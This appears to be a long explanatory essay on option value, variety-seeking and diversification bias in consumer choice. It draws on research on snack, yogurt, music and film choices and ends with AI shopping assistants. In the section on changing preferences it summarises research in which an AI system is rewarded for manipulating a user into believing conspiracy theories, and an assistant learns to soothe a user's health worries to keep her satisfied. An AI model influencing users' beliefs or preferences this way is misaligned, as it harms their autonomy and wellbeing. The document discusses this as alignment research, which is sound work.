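A shopper who buys three strawberry yogurts and one vanilla may expect to tire of strawberry. They may also expect to want vanilla one morning this week, without knowing which morning. In that case the mixed pack is a hedge, and its advantage is *option value*, the value of keeping several items available before knowing which will appeal.

David Kreps gave this idea its standard form in 1979, in a theorem about "preference for flexibility". He considered people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Suppose a person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and also meets one further condition of consistency. Kreps proved that they behave as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued each menu by the best item it offers under each possible taste. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral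 option value model of consumer product set choice*, write the value of a set $s$ as

$$V(s) = \sum_f P_f \,\max_{j \in s} V_{jf}$$

where $P_f$ is the probability of future situation $f$ and $V_{jf}$ is what item $j$ would be worth in it. The option value is the amount by which this exceeds the value of the best single item chosen now.

Suppose strawberry yogurt is worth 10 on warm mornings and 6 on cold ones, vanilla is worth 4 and 8, and both kinds of morning are equally likely. Strawberry averages 8 and vanilla averages 6. Someone who has both in the fridge can eat strawberry on warm mornings and vanilla on cold ones, for an average of 9. That is 1 point more than with strawberry alone, even though vanilla is worse on average.

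In this example the person eats one yogurt and the other has no further use. Kahn and Lehmann modelled the same kind of decision in *Modeling Choice Among Assortments* (1991). But people who buy four yogurts usually eat all four. *Flexibility in Consumer Purchasing for Uncertain Future Tastes* (Walsh, 1995) showed that even then, a mixture can be worth more than the same number of any one item, because the person can decide which item to eat on each occasion using information they did not have in the shop. They may even save the item they would enjoy most today for a day when they would enjoy it more.

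### What a pack is worth

Fox, Norman and Semple (2018), in *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products*, found an exact formula for this advantage. (This is Edward Fox, not the Fox who studied menu headings.) In their basic model, which has no satiation, a person buys $n$ items, $k_i$ of each kind $i$, and eats one on each occasion until none are left. The enjoyment from eating an item of kind $i$ is its base preference $U_i$ plus a random amount that represents the person's mood that day. The person learns their mood just before eating, and the random amounts follow the same Gumbel distribution as in the logit rule.

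The simplest mixed pack is one strawberry and one vanilla. The person will eat both, so the total always includes both base preferences, and the only choice is which to eat first. They do best by starting with the one they are more in the mood for. The larger of two Gumbel amounts is higher than a single one by $\ln 2$ on average, or about 0.69. This gain is the pair's option value, which a pack of two strawberries doesn't have.

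For any pack, the formula is

$$V = \ln\!\left(\frac{n!}{\prod_i k_i!}\right) + \sum_i k_i U_i + cn$$

The fraction is the number of different orders in which the person could eat the pack. The constant $c$, about 0.58, is the average mood and adds the same amount to every pack of a given size.

To prove the formula, assume it holds for packs of $n-1$ items. Someone who eats item $j$ now gets $U_j$, today's mood for $j$, and the value of the remaining pack. Apart from the mood, this comes to

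$$\ln\!\left(\frac{(n-1)!\;k_j}{\prod_i k_i!}\right) + \sum_i k_i U_i + c(n-1)$$

The person takes the best option, and with Gumbel moods its expected value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, plus $c$. Only the $k_j$ differ between options, and they add up to $n$. Summing therefore multiplies $(n-1)!$ by $n$, which makes it $n!$ and gives the formula for $n$ items.

The table applies it to four yogurts, with $U_A = 1$ for strawberry and $U_B = 0$ for vanilla. It leaves out the constant.

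| Pack | Possible orders | Logarithm of orders | Base preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Three A, one B | 4 | 1.39 | 3 | **4.39** |
| Two A, two B | 6 | 1.79 | 2 | 3.79 |

One vanilla costs a point of base preference but adds 1.39 points of flexibility. A second vanilla costs another point and adds only 0.41.

A shopper can find the best pack by adding one item at a time, taking the one with the highest $U_i - \ln(k_i+1)$, where $k_i$ is the number of item $i$ already in the basket. The first strawberry scores 1, the second 0.31 and the third −0.10, so a vanilla, at 0, goes in before the third strawberry. These falling scores look just like satiation, so an analyst who fitted one of the basket models described earlier could wrongly conclude that the shopper tires of strawberry, when the shopper is only unsure what they will want.

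A pack should therefore contain only the favourite when its lead over the runner-up is at least $\ln n$. This threshold is 0.69 for two yogurts, 1.39 for four and 1.95 for seven, so longer plans justify some variety even for people with quite a strong favourite.

These results do not depend much on the Gumbel distribution. Fox, Norman and Semple valued all ten possible packs of three snacks under six patterns of taste, drawing moods from normal and uniform distributions instead. The values correlated above 0.998 with those from the formula, although some nearly tied packs changed order. For packs of six, the correlation averaged 0.99 with normal moods and 0.97 with uniform ones.

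### Plans with fixed dates

If the shopper has to decide on Saturday which yogurt to eat each morning, each pack has only one possible order, so the logarithmic term disappears. Four strawberries are worth 4, three strawberries and a vanilla are worth 3, and two of each are worth 2.

In Read and Loewenstein's snack experiments, students assigned each snack to a particular class and received it on that date, even if they said they would now prefer another. The planners in the playlist and slideshow experiments also fixed the order in advance. None of these people could adjust their choices to their mood on the day, so option value cannot justify the variety they chose. A student could have regained a little flexibility by saving a snack for later, but nothing in the procedure encouraged this.

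A cautious person might also mix snacks as insurance against getting three they dislike. This still works when the dates are fixed, but only against uncertainty that lasts from week to week. If a person's mood for Snickers changes independently each week, choosing three Snickers already spreads the risk, and swapping one for Oreos does not spread it further. Tasting the snacks first should reduce lasting uncertainty, but it did not reduce the variety students chose. That result does not count against option value, which depends on future moods. The fixed dates are the stronger objection to the hedging defence.

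A defender of hedging can still argue that the students were applying a sensible shopping habit to a task it didn't suit. Supermarket shoppers don't have to decide in advance when they will eat each yogurt, so it makes sense to buy a mixture and choose from it later. If the students carried this habit over, their plans were mistakes, but we could not conclude that they also buy too much variety when they shop. However, the habit would not explain why so many of them put their repeated snack first and last, since someone stocking a cupboard has no need to think about order.

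In the Halloween experiment, children could eat their two chocolate bars in any order, so a mixed pair had option value. It was the better pair for any child whose preference between the bars was smaller than 0.69, which was probably true of most of them, since the bars were so alike. On this reading, the children who took both bars at one house, and always picked one of each, chose better on the whole than those who took one bar at each of two houses. Read and Loewenstein themselves note that most normative models favour combined choice, as when a diner picks the wine with the main course in mind.

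#### Lower enjoyment without a planning error

Galak and colleagues found that planners enjoyed their playlists and slideshows less when there were pauses. The model predicts lower enjoyment even for a perfect planner. If the yogurt eater could choose from a full shelf each morning, four mornings would be worth $4\ln(e+1)$, or 5.25, leaving out the same constant. The best plan with fixed dates is worth 4, so the planner loses 1.25 points by committing in advance. A well-chosen mixed pack, eaten in any order, recovers 0.39 points of this loss.

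The lower ratings are therefore poor evidence that the planners chose the wrong amount of variety. The basic model does not explain why the loss appeared only with pauses, but it could if we assume that moods change more over longer intervals. The planners' poor choices of gambles are harder to defend as hedging, because how good a gamble is does not depend on mood.

### How much variety would a good hedge contain?

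According to the formula, the best pack is the most likely tally of $n$ independent choices made at the time from a full shelf. With a gap of 1, a person chooses strawberry 73% of the time. Four such choices produce three strawberries and one vanilla 42% of the time, four strawberries 29% of the time, and two of each 23% of the time, which is the same ranking as in the table.

This lets us estimate how much variety people should take. Fox, Norman and Semple asked 168 business students how often they would choose each of their three favourite snacks, and they list seven patterns of answer, which cover 92 of the students. The most common pattern, from 32 students, was 50%, 30% and 20%. By the formula, the best pack of three for these students is two of the favourite and one of the second favourite. Three different snacks would be the best pack for 17 of the 92 and would tie for best for another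 25, so at most 46% would take three different snacks if they all chose a best pack. Read and Loewenstein's standard advance group took three different snacks about as often (45%), but Simonson's did so more often (64%).

The formula also limits how far hedging could make advance choices differ from choices made at the time. A pack of three different snacks is best only for someone who is at most twice as likely to want their favourite as their third favourite. Choosing at the time, such a person would take the same snack three times in at most 16% of cases. For someone whose best pack contains two kinds, the limit is 44%. In Read and Loewenstein's standard advance group, 10 students took one kind, 21 took two and 25 took three. If all those packs had been optimal, at most 41% of similar students choosing at the time should have taken the same snack three times, but 46% did.

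That difference is well within sampling error. But 41% is a ceiling, reached only if every student's tastes lie exactly at the limit. So the students probably planned more variety than hedging would justify, even if they could have eaten the snacks in any order. The calculation assumes that moods are independent from one week to the next. If people repeat a snack partly out of habit, hedging could explain a larger gap.

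### Choosing from a stocked fridge

Once the pack is at home, the model makes a surprising prediction about what the person eats. In the proof above, the options differed only in $k_j$ and the mood of the day. The best rule is therefore to eat the item with the highest $\ln k_j$ plus mood, and the chance of eating $j$ next is

$$P(j) = \frac{k_j}{\sum_i k_i}$$

With three strawberry yogurts and one vanilla in the fridge, the person eats strawberry next with probability 3/4, whatever the values of $U_A$ and $U_B$. They will eventually eat all four yogurts, so their base preferences affect the total utility but not the best order. This independence from base preferences holds for any distribution of moods that is the same for every item, although the figure of 3/4 depends on the Gumbel distribution.

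A system that learns people's tastes from what they eat at home can get those tastes backwards. Suppose somebody else bought three vanillas and one strawberry. The strawberry lover, with a gap of 1, eats vanilla first 75% of the time, saving the only strawberry for a morning when they especially want it. These first choices reflect what was in the fridge, not the person's taste, so a static learner that records them would estimate a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, in favour of vanilla.

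Eating from stock can also be mistaken for satiation. Suppose a person has two of each flavour and picks at random from what is left. If they start with strawberry, one strawberry and two vanillas remain, so they switch flavours on the second morning 67% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who chooses the flavour by tossing a coin. The earlier learner made a similar error because it had no record that strawberry had run out. Here both flavours are still available, so the learner needs data on how many of each item were left, not just which items were available.

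What the person buys is much more informative than what they eat. If they chose three strawberries and one vanilla for themselves, and chose the best pack, the gap must lie between $\ln 1.5$ and $\ln 4$, or 0.41 and 1.39. A smaller gap would favour two of each, and a larger one would favour four strawberries. A learner that ignored option value would have trouble explaining this basket without assuming satiation or a liking for variety itself.

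Taste matters again when the person can skip yogurt altogether, because they can then avoid eating the flavour they like less. The yogurts left at the end of the week may therefore be better evidence of a person's tastes than the order in which they ate the rest.

### Do people hedge in practice?

Fox, Pulgar and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, tested both parts of the theory, which packs people choose and how they consume them. They ran one large choice experiment and two smaller ones that followed people over time, and analysed yogurt purchases from a panel covering several markets. They report that the experiments support strategic choice and that people's consumption does not fit variety-seeking or diversification bias.

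The predicted pattern of consumption can't distinguish a strategic person from a careless one, because someone who reached into the fridge without looking would also take strawberry three times out of four. Ruling out carelessness requires other evidence, such as ratings showing that people ate each item on a day when it particularly appealed. The pattern can, however, rule out a person who always eats what they would most enjoy today. With one strawberry and three vanillas left, that person would take the strawberry 73% of the time, while a strategic person would take it 25%.

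The panel provides a sharper test, since hedging and satiation lead to opposite predictions there. If people mix flavours because they expect to tire of them, those who eat yogurt less often need less variety, because they have longer to recover between servings. Fox, Pulgar and Semple's hedging theory predicts that these people will buy more variety.

This is because slow eaters often skip yogurt. For example, a person might have four mornings until the next shopping trip and be able to have porridge instead on any of them. If porridge is worth 0, the same as vanilla, the best pack of four is still three strawberries and one vanilla. If porridge is worth 2.5, the person would want yogurt on fewer than one morning in four even with a full shelf, and the best pack becomes two of each flavour. The third strawberry is useful only if they want strawberry on three of the four mornings, which is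 now less likely than wanting vanilla on two. Fox, Norman and Semple had already proved that being able to skip never shifts the best pack towards a person's favourites.

The yogurt purchases supported the hedging prediction and are the best evidence against satiation as the main reason for mixed baskets. But slow and fast eaters may differ in other ways. People who eat a lot of yogurt may do so because they have found a flavour they love, which would lead them to buy less variety even if nobody hedged. Changes in the same household's baskets as it eats faster or slower are more convincing than differences between households.

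The result is also consistent with the experiments where people planned snacks for three days or three weeks. Those who had first answered for days chose less variety for weeks, as the satiation account predicts. But the plans were for set occasions, so they had no option value. People could consider both satiation and flexibility, and which matters more could depend on whether they can choose again later.

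#### Flexibility and loyalty together

Guo (2010), in *Capturing Consumption Flexibility in Assortment Choice from Scanner Panel Data*, tried to separate the two motives using purchase records alone. The model treats buying and eating as separate stages, and allows what a person ate earlier to affect how much they enjoy a flavour later. According to a 2011 summary by HKUST, Guo's university in Hong Kong, the data covered several hundred households from January 1986 to August 1988. Guo estimated the model on people living alone, so differences in taste between family members could not explain mixed baskets.

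Guo found that eating a flavour made people more likely to want it again, but that they still bought a mix of flavours because they were unsure what they would want. The exception was mixed berry, which people tended to buy on its own. In the model, this is because they were fairly certain how much they would enjoy it. In a simulation, making people less certain about cherry raised its sales by 33%.

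This shows that shoppers can buy several flavours without being tired of any of them. It is weaker evidence that they do not tire of a flavour from one morning to the next. Nobody recorded when people ate the yogurt, so the model had to infer the timing from purchases. Purchase data can hide day-to-day satiation, as with the brand-choice data described earlier.

#### A good reason given too much weight

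People may also hedge for a good reason and overdo it. Gorji and colleagues tested this by asking about 400 Americans to imagine that they needed physiotherapy but did not know whether it would take 5 sessions or 25. Participants chose between insurers, each offering three clinics that differed in quality and distance. In separate tasks, they chose between single clinics, with and without knowing the number of sessions. From these answers, the researchers could calculate how much the flexibility of each insurer's set of clinics should have been worth to participants.

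A person who valued flexibility correctly would give it a weight of 1. The estimated weight was 3.9, with a standard error of 0.8. In a second experiment, where the treatment took either 1 session or 99, the weight was 6.0, with a standard error of 1.8. So people responded to option value, but treated it as worth several times what their own answers implied. In the example of warm and cold mornings, a person with a weight of 3.9 would value having both flavours at 8 + 3.9 = 11.9, so they would choose that over a yogurt worth 11 every morning, even though having both is really worth 9.

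The same weight would also change the pack of four. Three strawberries and one vanilla would seem worth 8.4 and two of each 9.0, so the person would buy two of each. That pack is really worth 3.79, less than four strawberries. We don't know whether people give flexibility this much weight when buying yogurt. The insurance choices were imaginary, the stakes were medical, and people may have preferred sets with several good clinics without thinking about future situations. But the result shows that extra variety can be both a mistake and a sensible hedge.

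### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The obvious experiment would change only whether people can choose the order later. Participants would visit a laboratory four times, eat one snack there each time, and pick all four snacks on the first visit. Half would also assign each snack to a visit then, while the other half would choose from their remaining snacks at each visit. Within each half, some people would come on consecutive days and others once a week.

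| Change | Hedging with option value | Expected satiation | Habit of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fixed order to free order | More variety | No change | No change |
| From daily to weekly visits | No change | Less variety, unless people ignore the interval | No change |
| From compulsory snacks to skipping most of them | More variety | Less variety, or no change | No change |

Testing the last row would require another group who could decline a snack and have something else. The researchers would need about 100 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 in the average number of kinds of snack, judging by how much the students in the snack study varied.

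If people choose more variety when they can eat the snacks in any order, that would show they respond to option value, but they could still be choosing too much variety. To test this, the researchers could ignore some participants' choices and randomly give them either four of their favourite snack or three of it and one of their second favourite. Everybody would rate each snack while eating it. For people whose favourite leads by less than $\ln 4$, the mixed pack should bring more total enjoyment when they can choose the order and less when they can't. If four of the favourite brought more enjoyment in both cases, the extra variety would be a mistake even when people can choose the order.

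## Which should count: what people plan, what they enjoy or what they remember?

The experiment proposed above would judge each pack of snacks by how much people enjoyed eating it. A mixed pack could do badly on that test and still be what the person meant to choose, or something they look back on fondly. So we need to choose a standard before we can say that people take too much variety. We could compare what people get with what they planned, add up their experienced utility, or ask them afterwards how good it was.

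These standards can favour different plans. Suppose somebody plans a week of dinners on Sunday. Pizza is worth 10 points of enjoyment to them, curry 8 and lentil stew 6. As with the yogurt eater, a dish loses 3 points if they ate it the night before, and one day without it restores full enjoyment. They also want to eat more healthily, so on reflection they value each lentil dinner at 5 points more than the enjoyment it brings. A made-up rule scores their memory of the week by averaging their enjoyment of the best dinner and the last one, then adding a point for each different dish.

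| Plan | Enjoyment | Value on reflection | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza and curry on alternate nights, starting with pizza | **64** | 64 | 12 |
| Lentils every other night, with pizza twice and curry once in between | 52 | **72** | 11 |
| Seven different dishes, ending with pizza | 50 | 55 | **17** |

The last plan consists of pizza, curry, lentils and four other dishes worth 6, 6, 7 and 7. The person enjoys this week the least but remembers it most fondly.

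### Fond memories of worse songs

Enjoyment and memory also differed in experiments by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*. People switched to options they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. But in three of the studies, they later rated varied sequences that included less-liked items higher overall than sequences of preferred items only. Ratner and colleagues also tested whether the less-liked items made the favourites more enjoyable by contrast, and found no evidence that they did.

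*A Variety of Effects* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004), an unpublished working paper, reanalysed the fifth of these experiments. In that experiment, 59 people rated 12 popular songs, then chose one to hear on each of 20 occasions and rated it again. For ten of the choices they had three songs to pick from. For the other ten they had six, including three they were known to dislike. Ratner and colleagues expected nobody to choose the disliked songs, but people chose them 23% of the time. People chose the best available song 49.9% of the time when they had three songs and 35.3% when they had six. Weighting the average ratings by how often people chose each song gives about 67 points out of 100 per play with three songs and 59 with six.

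Ratner and colleagues had concluded that people did not tire of their top-ranked songs, so satiation could not explain the switching. Brown and Feinberg did find satiation, with ratings peaking at around the second hearing and then falling, but people became more likely to choose a song the more often they had heard it. Some of this apparent inertia may just be taste, because the choice model recorded whether a song was the best one available but not how much the person liked the others. A song's past plays therefore partly reflect how much the person liked it. There is no sign that people switched to avoid repetition. Brown and Feinberg think that the extra songs distracted people from their favourites.

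People rate only the songs they choose, so the model corrects for the poorer choices they made from the larger set. After this correction, the same song scored about 12 points higher when people had chosen it from six songs than from three. If people remember how a song felt but forget why they chose it, they may come to associate variety with enjoyment, which could explain the fond memories.

This explanation is speculative, since the reanalysis did not measure memory. The 12-point difference also depends heavily on the statistical correction. In the raw averages, the top three songs scored only 1 to 4 points higher when they came from the larger set. "Variety" here also means the number of songs on offer, whereas the memory finding concerns the variety people heard.

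A simpler explanation is that people don't add up every moment of an experience when they look back on it. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993), 32 people rated pleasant and unpleasant film clips while watching them and again afterwards. Their later ratings depended little on how long each clip had lasted. If people remember dinners in the same way, a fourth excellent pizza adds little to their memory of the week, while a new dish gives them something else to remember.

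Memory can also change enjoyment. In an experiment by Galak's team that Scientific American (2009) describes, people returned to a favourite song three weeks after tiring of it. They regained significantly more of their enjoyment if they first recalled other music they had heard since. A varied week might therefore make next week's pizza slightly better, if the person remembers the variety.

The case for counting what people remember is stronger for a holiday, which they may talk about for years, than for a Wednesday dinner. In the example, the person gives up 14 points of enjoyment for a week they remember more fondly but may forget by the end of the month. Asking people at the end of each week how they liked their meals measures what they remember, perhaps without anyone having decided to use that standard. Asking after each dinner comes closer to measuring enjoyment.

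### What people endorse in advance

The main argument for counting what people plan is that they consider their long-term interests more when temptation is still far off. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) tested this with real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, and between instant-win and prize-draw lottery tickets. It defined a vice as an option that brings a small reward now but a large drawback later, and a virtue as the opposite. People chose more virtues, and mixed virtues and vices more, when they chose in advance than when they chose at the time.

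People could be picking more highbrow films in advance partly because they mix more when they choose several at once. Suppose a person would choose a lowbrow film every time if asked on the night, but likes to mix when choosing several films together. They will pick more highbrow films in advance, even with no more self-control than usual. *Mixing virtue and vice* ends with the question of which kind of choice is closer to what people "really" want, and does not claim that the experiments answer it.

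People also make such plans when they rent films. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD service. Customers listed the films they wanted, kept up to three at a time and paid no late fees. Survey ratings placed each film on a scale from "want", such as an action film, to "should", such as a documentary. The same customer would keep a wartime documentary about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

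Customers also sometimes rented two films in one order and returned them in the other. They did this 13.3% of the time when the film rented first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was less of one. The difference is small, although some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so they couldn't change the order.

A customer with three rented films at home, like someone with several yogurts in the fridge, may sensibly keep a documentary for an evening when they are in the mood for one. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the same customers kept "should" films for less time, relative to other films, as they gained experience. They take this to mean that people learned to control their impatience. But customers may instead have learned to stop renting documentaries they never felt like watching, in which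 case the mistake was in their original plans.

The effect in groceries is smaller still. *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) analysed over a million orders from a North American online grocer. For orders placed two to five days before delivery, the share of spending on fresh food rose by 0.24 percentage points with each extra day, or 37 cents on an average order of about $155. Orders placed one day ahead did not fit the pattern, as they were about as healthy as those placed two days ahead. The paper also notes that people may order earlier in circumstances that lead them to shop more healthily anyway. The records don't show whether customers ate the food they bought.

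Planning has another advantage, unrelated to temptation. A varied diet makes it easier to get all the nutrients a person needs, but nobody can taste this benefit during a single dinner, because it depends on the whole week's meals. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) argue in *Choice Bracketing*, the review whose studies Wong and Feldman later repeated, that people usually do better when they consider all their choices together, because they can take all the consequences into account. But they also think that considering choices separately sometimes leads to better decisions. This could happen if somebody who has planned lentils for Thursday feels free to have a second pizza on Monday, and then doesn't eat the lentils.

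#### Goals and forecasts

Sunday's plan combines goals with forecasts, and only the forecasts can be wrong about enjoyment. Suppose the person contracts time and expects a dish to lose 3 points if they had it on either of the last two nights, although one day off is enough to recover. They then expect 49 points of enjoyment from alternating pizza and curry, 40 from the lentil plan and 50 from seven different dishes. If they cared only about enjoyment, they would choose the seven dishes and lose 14 points compared with alternating. This is a small example of diversification bias, and telling them how quickly they recover would change their mind.

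Their wish to eat healthily is different because it doesn't depend on a forecast of satiation. With 5 points added for each lentil dinner, the lentil plan scores highest whether they overestimate satiation (60 points, against 55 for the seven dishes and 49 for pizza and curry) or forecast it correctly (72, against 55 and 64). Evidence that people overestimate satiation is a good reason to distrust the plan with seven dishes, but not to remove the lentils. In the snack experiments, it would matter whether a student chose peanuts because they expected to be tired of Snickers or because they wanted to eat less chocolate.

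### Enjoyment and impulse

The case for counting what people enjoy in the moment is that they know how they feel while they are eating. On Sunday they could only guess whether they would want curry on Wednesday, and people are poor at predicting how their own tastes will change. The planners who enjoyed their playlists and slideshows less also support this view, with the reservations given earlier. If the purpose of a dinner is enjoyment, it seems odd to overrule the person eating it.

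But choosing something at the time does not prove that a person enjoys it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move it. (This is Jon Kleinberg, not the Robert Kleinberg who introduced recharging bandits.)

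Their model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and treats the reflective system's preferences as what the person actually wants. After each item, such as a video, the reflective system still wants more with probability $q$. While it does, an item is worth $v$ to it on average, and the time spent on that item would be worth $W$ elsewhere. The impulsive system takes the next item with probability $p$, whether or not the reflective system has had enough. The expected length and benefit of a visit are

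$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the person wants, and the second covers those they go on to watch anyway.

Take $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. With no impulsive watching, the average visit lasts 5 items and brings a benefit of 2.5. If the platform makes its videos harder to resist, so that $p = 0.5$, the visit grows to 6 items and the benefit falls to 1.5. If it makes them more interesting instead, raising $q$ to 5/6, the visit also grows to 6 items but the benefit rises to 3. The platform sees the same increase in viewing either way. If it keeps raising $p$, visits approach 7.5 items while the benefit falls to zero, and then the person stops coming.

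Having had enough is a form of satiation, and Kleinberg and colleagues also give a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Satiation made the yogurt eater switch, but in this model a satiated person can keep choosing the same thing. The songs that people chose more often as they enjoyed them less may be a mild example. A learner that infers satiation only from switching would miss these cases.

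Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms use information beyond how long people stay to find out which content is like chips and which is like salad. They side with the reflective self, which seems to favour counting what people plan. But in their model that self correctly predicts the value of a visit, whereas people who choose snacks in advance often misjudge how satiated they will be. The model also draws the value of each item independently, so it can't be used to decide whether the next dinner should be pizza again or curry.

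### When preferences themselves change

Some conflicts are between a person's judgements at different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI system should aim for when people's judgements change and the system can influence the change. They write $R_{\theta}$ for how a person would evaluate an action in the cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Of the eight objectives they compare, three roughly match the standards in this section:

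$$\underbrace{\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{initial}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{real-time}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{final}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. Under the initial objective, the person as they were at the start judges every step, as in a plan. Under the real-time objective, the person judges each step as it happens, as in experienced utility. Under the final objective, the person as they are at the end judges every step. This is only loosely like memory, which tends to neglect how long an experience lasted.

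Each objective can reward a system for doing something objectionable. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he believes them, he rates seeing more at 100. Over three steps, showing him the theories each time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 under the real-time objective, while leaving him alone scores 30, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under the final objective, showing him the theories is worthwhile even if there is only one step. The initial objective protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he already believes the theories, it rewards the system for keeping him convinced.

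The mathematics alone doesn't determine which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same structure, in which a digital trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise and she is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would side with her later self but with Bob's earlier self. Each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be cautious or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

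#### Does satiation change what a person wants?

If this applied to satiation, there would be no right answer about pizza either. Somebody who wants pizza on Monday but not on Tuesday would count as two people with different preferences, and a system would have to choose which of them to satisfy. The table shows which week of dinners would then be best under each objective, considering only enjoyment.

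| Objective | Plan with the highest score | Actual enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Pizza every night | 52 |
| Real-time | Pizza and curry on alternate nights | 64 |
| Final | Six pizzas, then curry | 53 |

The initial and final objectives both produce silly plans. The initial objective scores every pizza at 10, the value the person gave it before eating the first one. Under the final objective, the plan puts curry last so that by the end of the week the person has recovered from pizza and, in retrospect, values all six pizzas at 10.

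Carroll and colleagues suggest that satiation should generally not count as a change in the reward function, though they call it debatable whether not wanting breakfast right after breakfast is such a change. Recent meals can instead be included in the situation $s_t$, as with yesterday's yogurt. The person would then agree on Monday, on Tuesday and at the end of the week that they like pizza, but less on the day after eating it. All three objectives now favor alternating pizza and curry, because they all use the same reward function.

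Carroll and colleagues warn that adding a person's cognitive state to the description does not resolve such conflicts in general. For Bob, it would probably just mean adopting the real-time objective without defending it. Satiation is different because a person who is tired of pizza does not think they were wrong to want it the day before, while Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about what he should see in either state. So when satiation changes enjoyment and base preference stays fixed, nobody has to decide which self should count, and the remaining question is the factual one of how satiated the person will be on each night.

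In practice, a system has to distinguish satiation from a lasting change of taste. Methods that learn rewards from people's feedback usually include in the reward whatever affects that feedback, so a static learner that updates its estimates every day would record a lasting change of taste after each pizza. When someone's liking for a dish has been falling for months, as the refugees' liking for their rations did, it may be hard to tell whether they are satiated or their taste has changed.

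The lentils are a harder case, because the person may want pizza on Wednesday even if they are not tired of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might even learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy without them.

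The most cautious of the eight objectives allows the assistant to act only in ways that every version of Alice considers at least as good as having no assistant. The Alice who made the rule would object to the assistant ordering the burger, and the Alice who is hungry now may object to it pushing her to eat a salad. The assistant would then do nothing, and Alice could order the burger herself.

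## How should an assistant plan a user's consumption ahead of time?

Alice's assistant was hypothetical, but companies now sell assistants that could order her burger. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes Dots as proactive assistants that take on continuing tasks and learn how a user likes things done. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the US can also approve a purchase and have ChatGPT complete it, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant Muse "books, buys and negotiates" for its users. Muse can also order groceries from the delivery company Gopuff, and they can arrive in as little as 15 minutes, according to *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff* (Bussey, 2026).

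*Instacart, Shipt launch AI-powered shopping assistants* (Moran, 2026) describes two grocery assistants that fill a cart from a conversation or a photo. Customers can ask Instacart's assistant for "easy weeknight dinners for four". It learns their favourite brands from past orders and adds only what their shop has in stock, according to *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Melo* (2026) presents a music recommendation agent that is built on a language model and runs in a live service.

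Fast delivery lets people choose lunch shortly before eating it, so an assistant doesn't have to settle Friday's lunch on Sunday. It can also ask the user at the right moment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that since late October 2026, Dots have been able to text some US users without waiting for a message from them. The order history is the weak point because it doesn't record what people ate or when.

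### Do language models plan too much variety?

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. The researchers asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked the same number of items for each person. As in the podcast experiment described earlier, the researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the picks were spread over categories such as comedy and drama. The table shows how many standard deviations each set's entropy fell below that of a random selection.

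| Who chose | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The person | −0.36 | – |
| Agent with no personal information | −0.10 | −1.05 |
| Agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history | −0.37 | −0.49 |
| Agent with the person's own picks from that catalogue | −0.39 | −1.72 |
| Agent with both | −0.38 | −1.08 |

When the agents chose everything at once, the one that knew nothing about the person picked a more varied set than the person did. The personalised agents' sets were about as varied as people's. But the people were also choosing several items together, which often increases variety, so an agent that matches them may be copying this diversification bias instead of correcting it.

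All the agents picked less variety when they chose one item at a time. People also pick less variety when they choose each item at the time than when they choose in advance, but the agents may have done so for a different reason. Some agents had a list of the person's own picks, and the researchers added each new pick to it, so one thriller could make the next more likely. The other agents apparently saw only a catalogue with their earlier picks removed, and without a list of those picks it would be hard to balance the set.

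Most of the personalised agents also failed to preserve differences between people. Someone who chose an unusually varied set was generally no more likely to get a varied set from their agent. The main exception was the agent that was given the person's own picks and chose the whole set at once.

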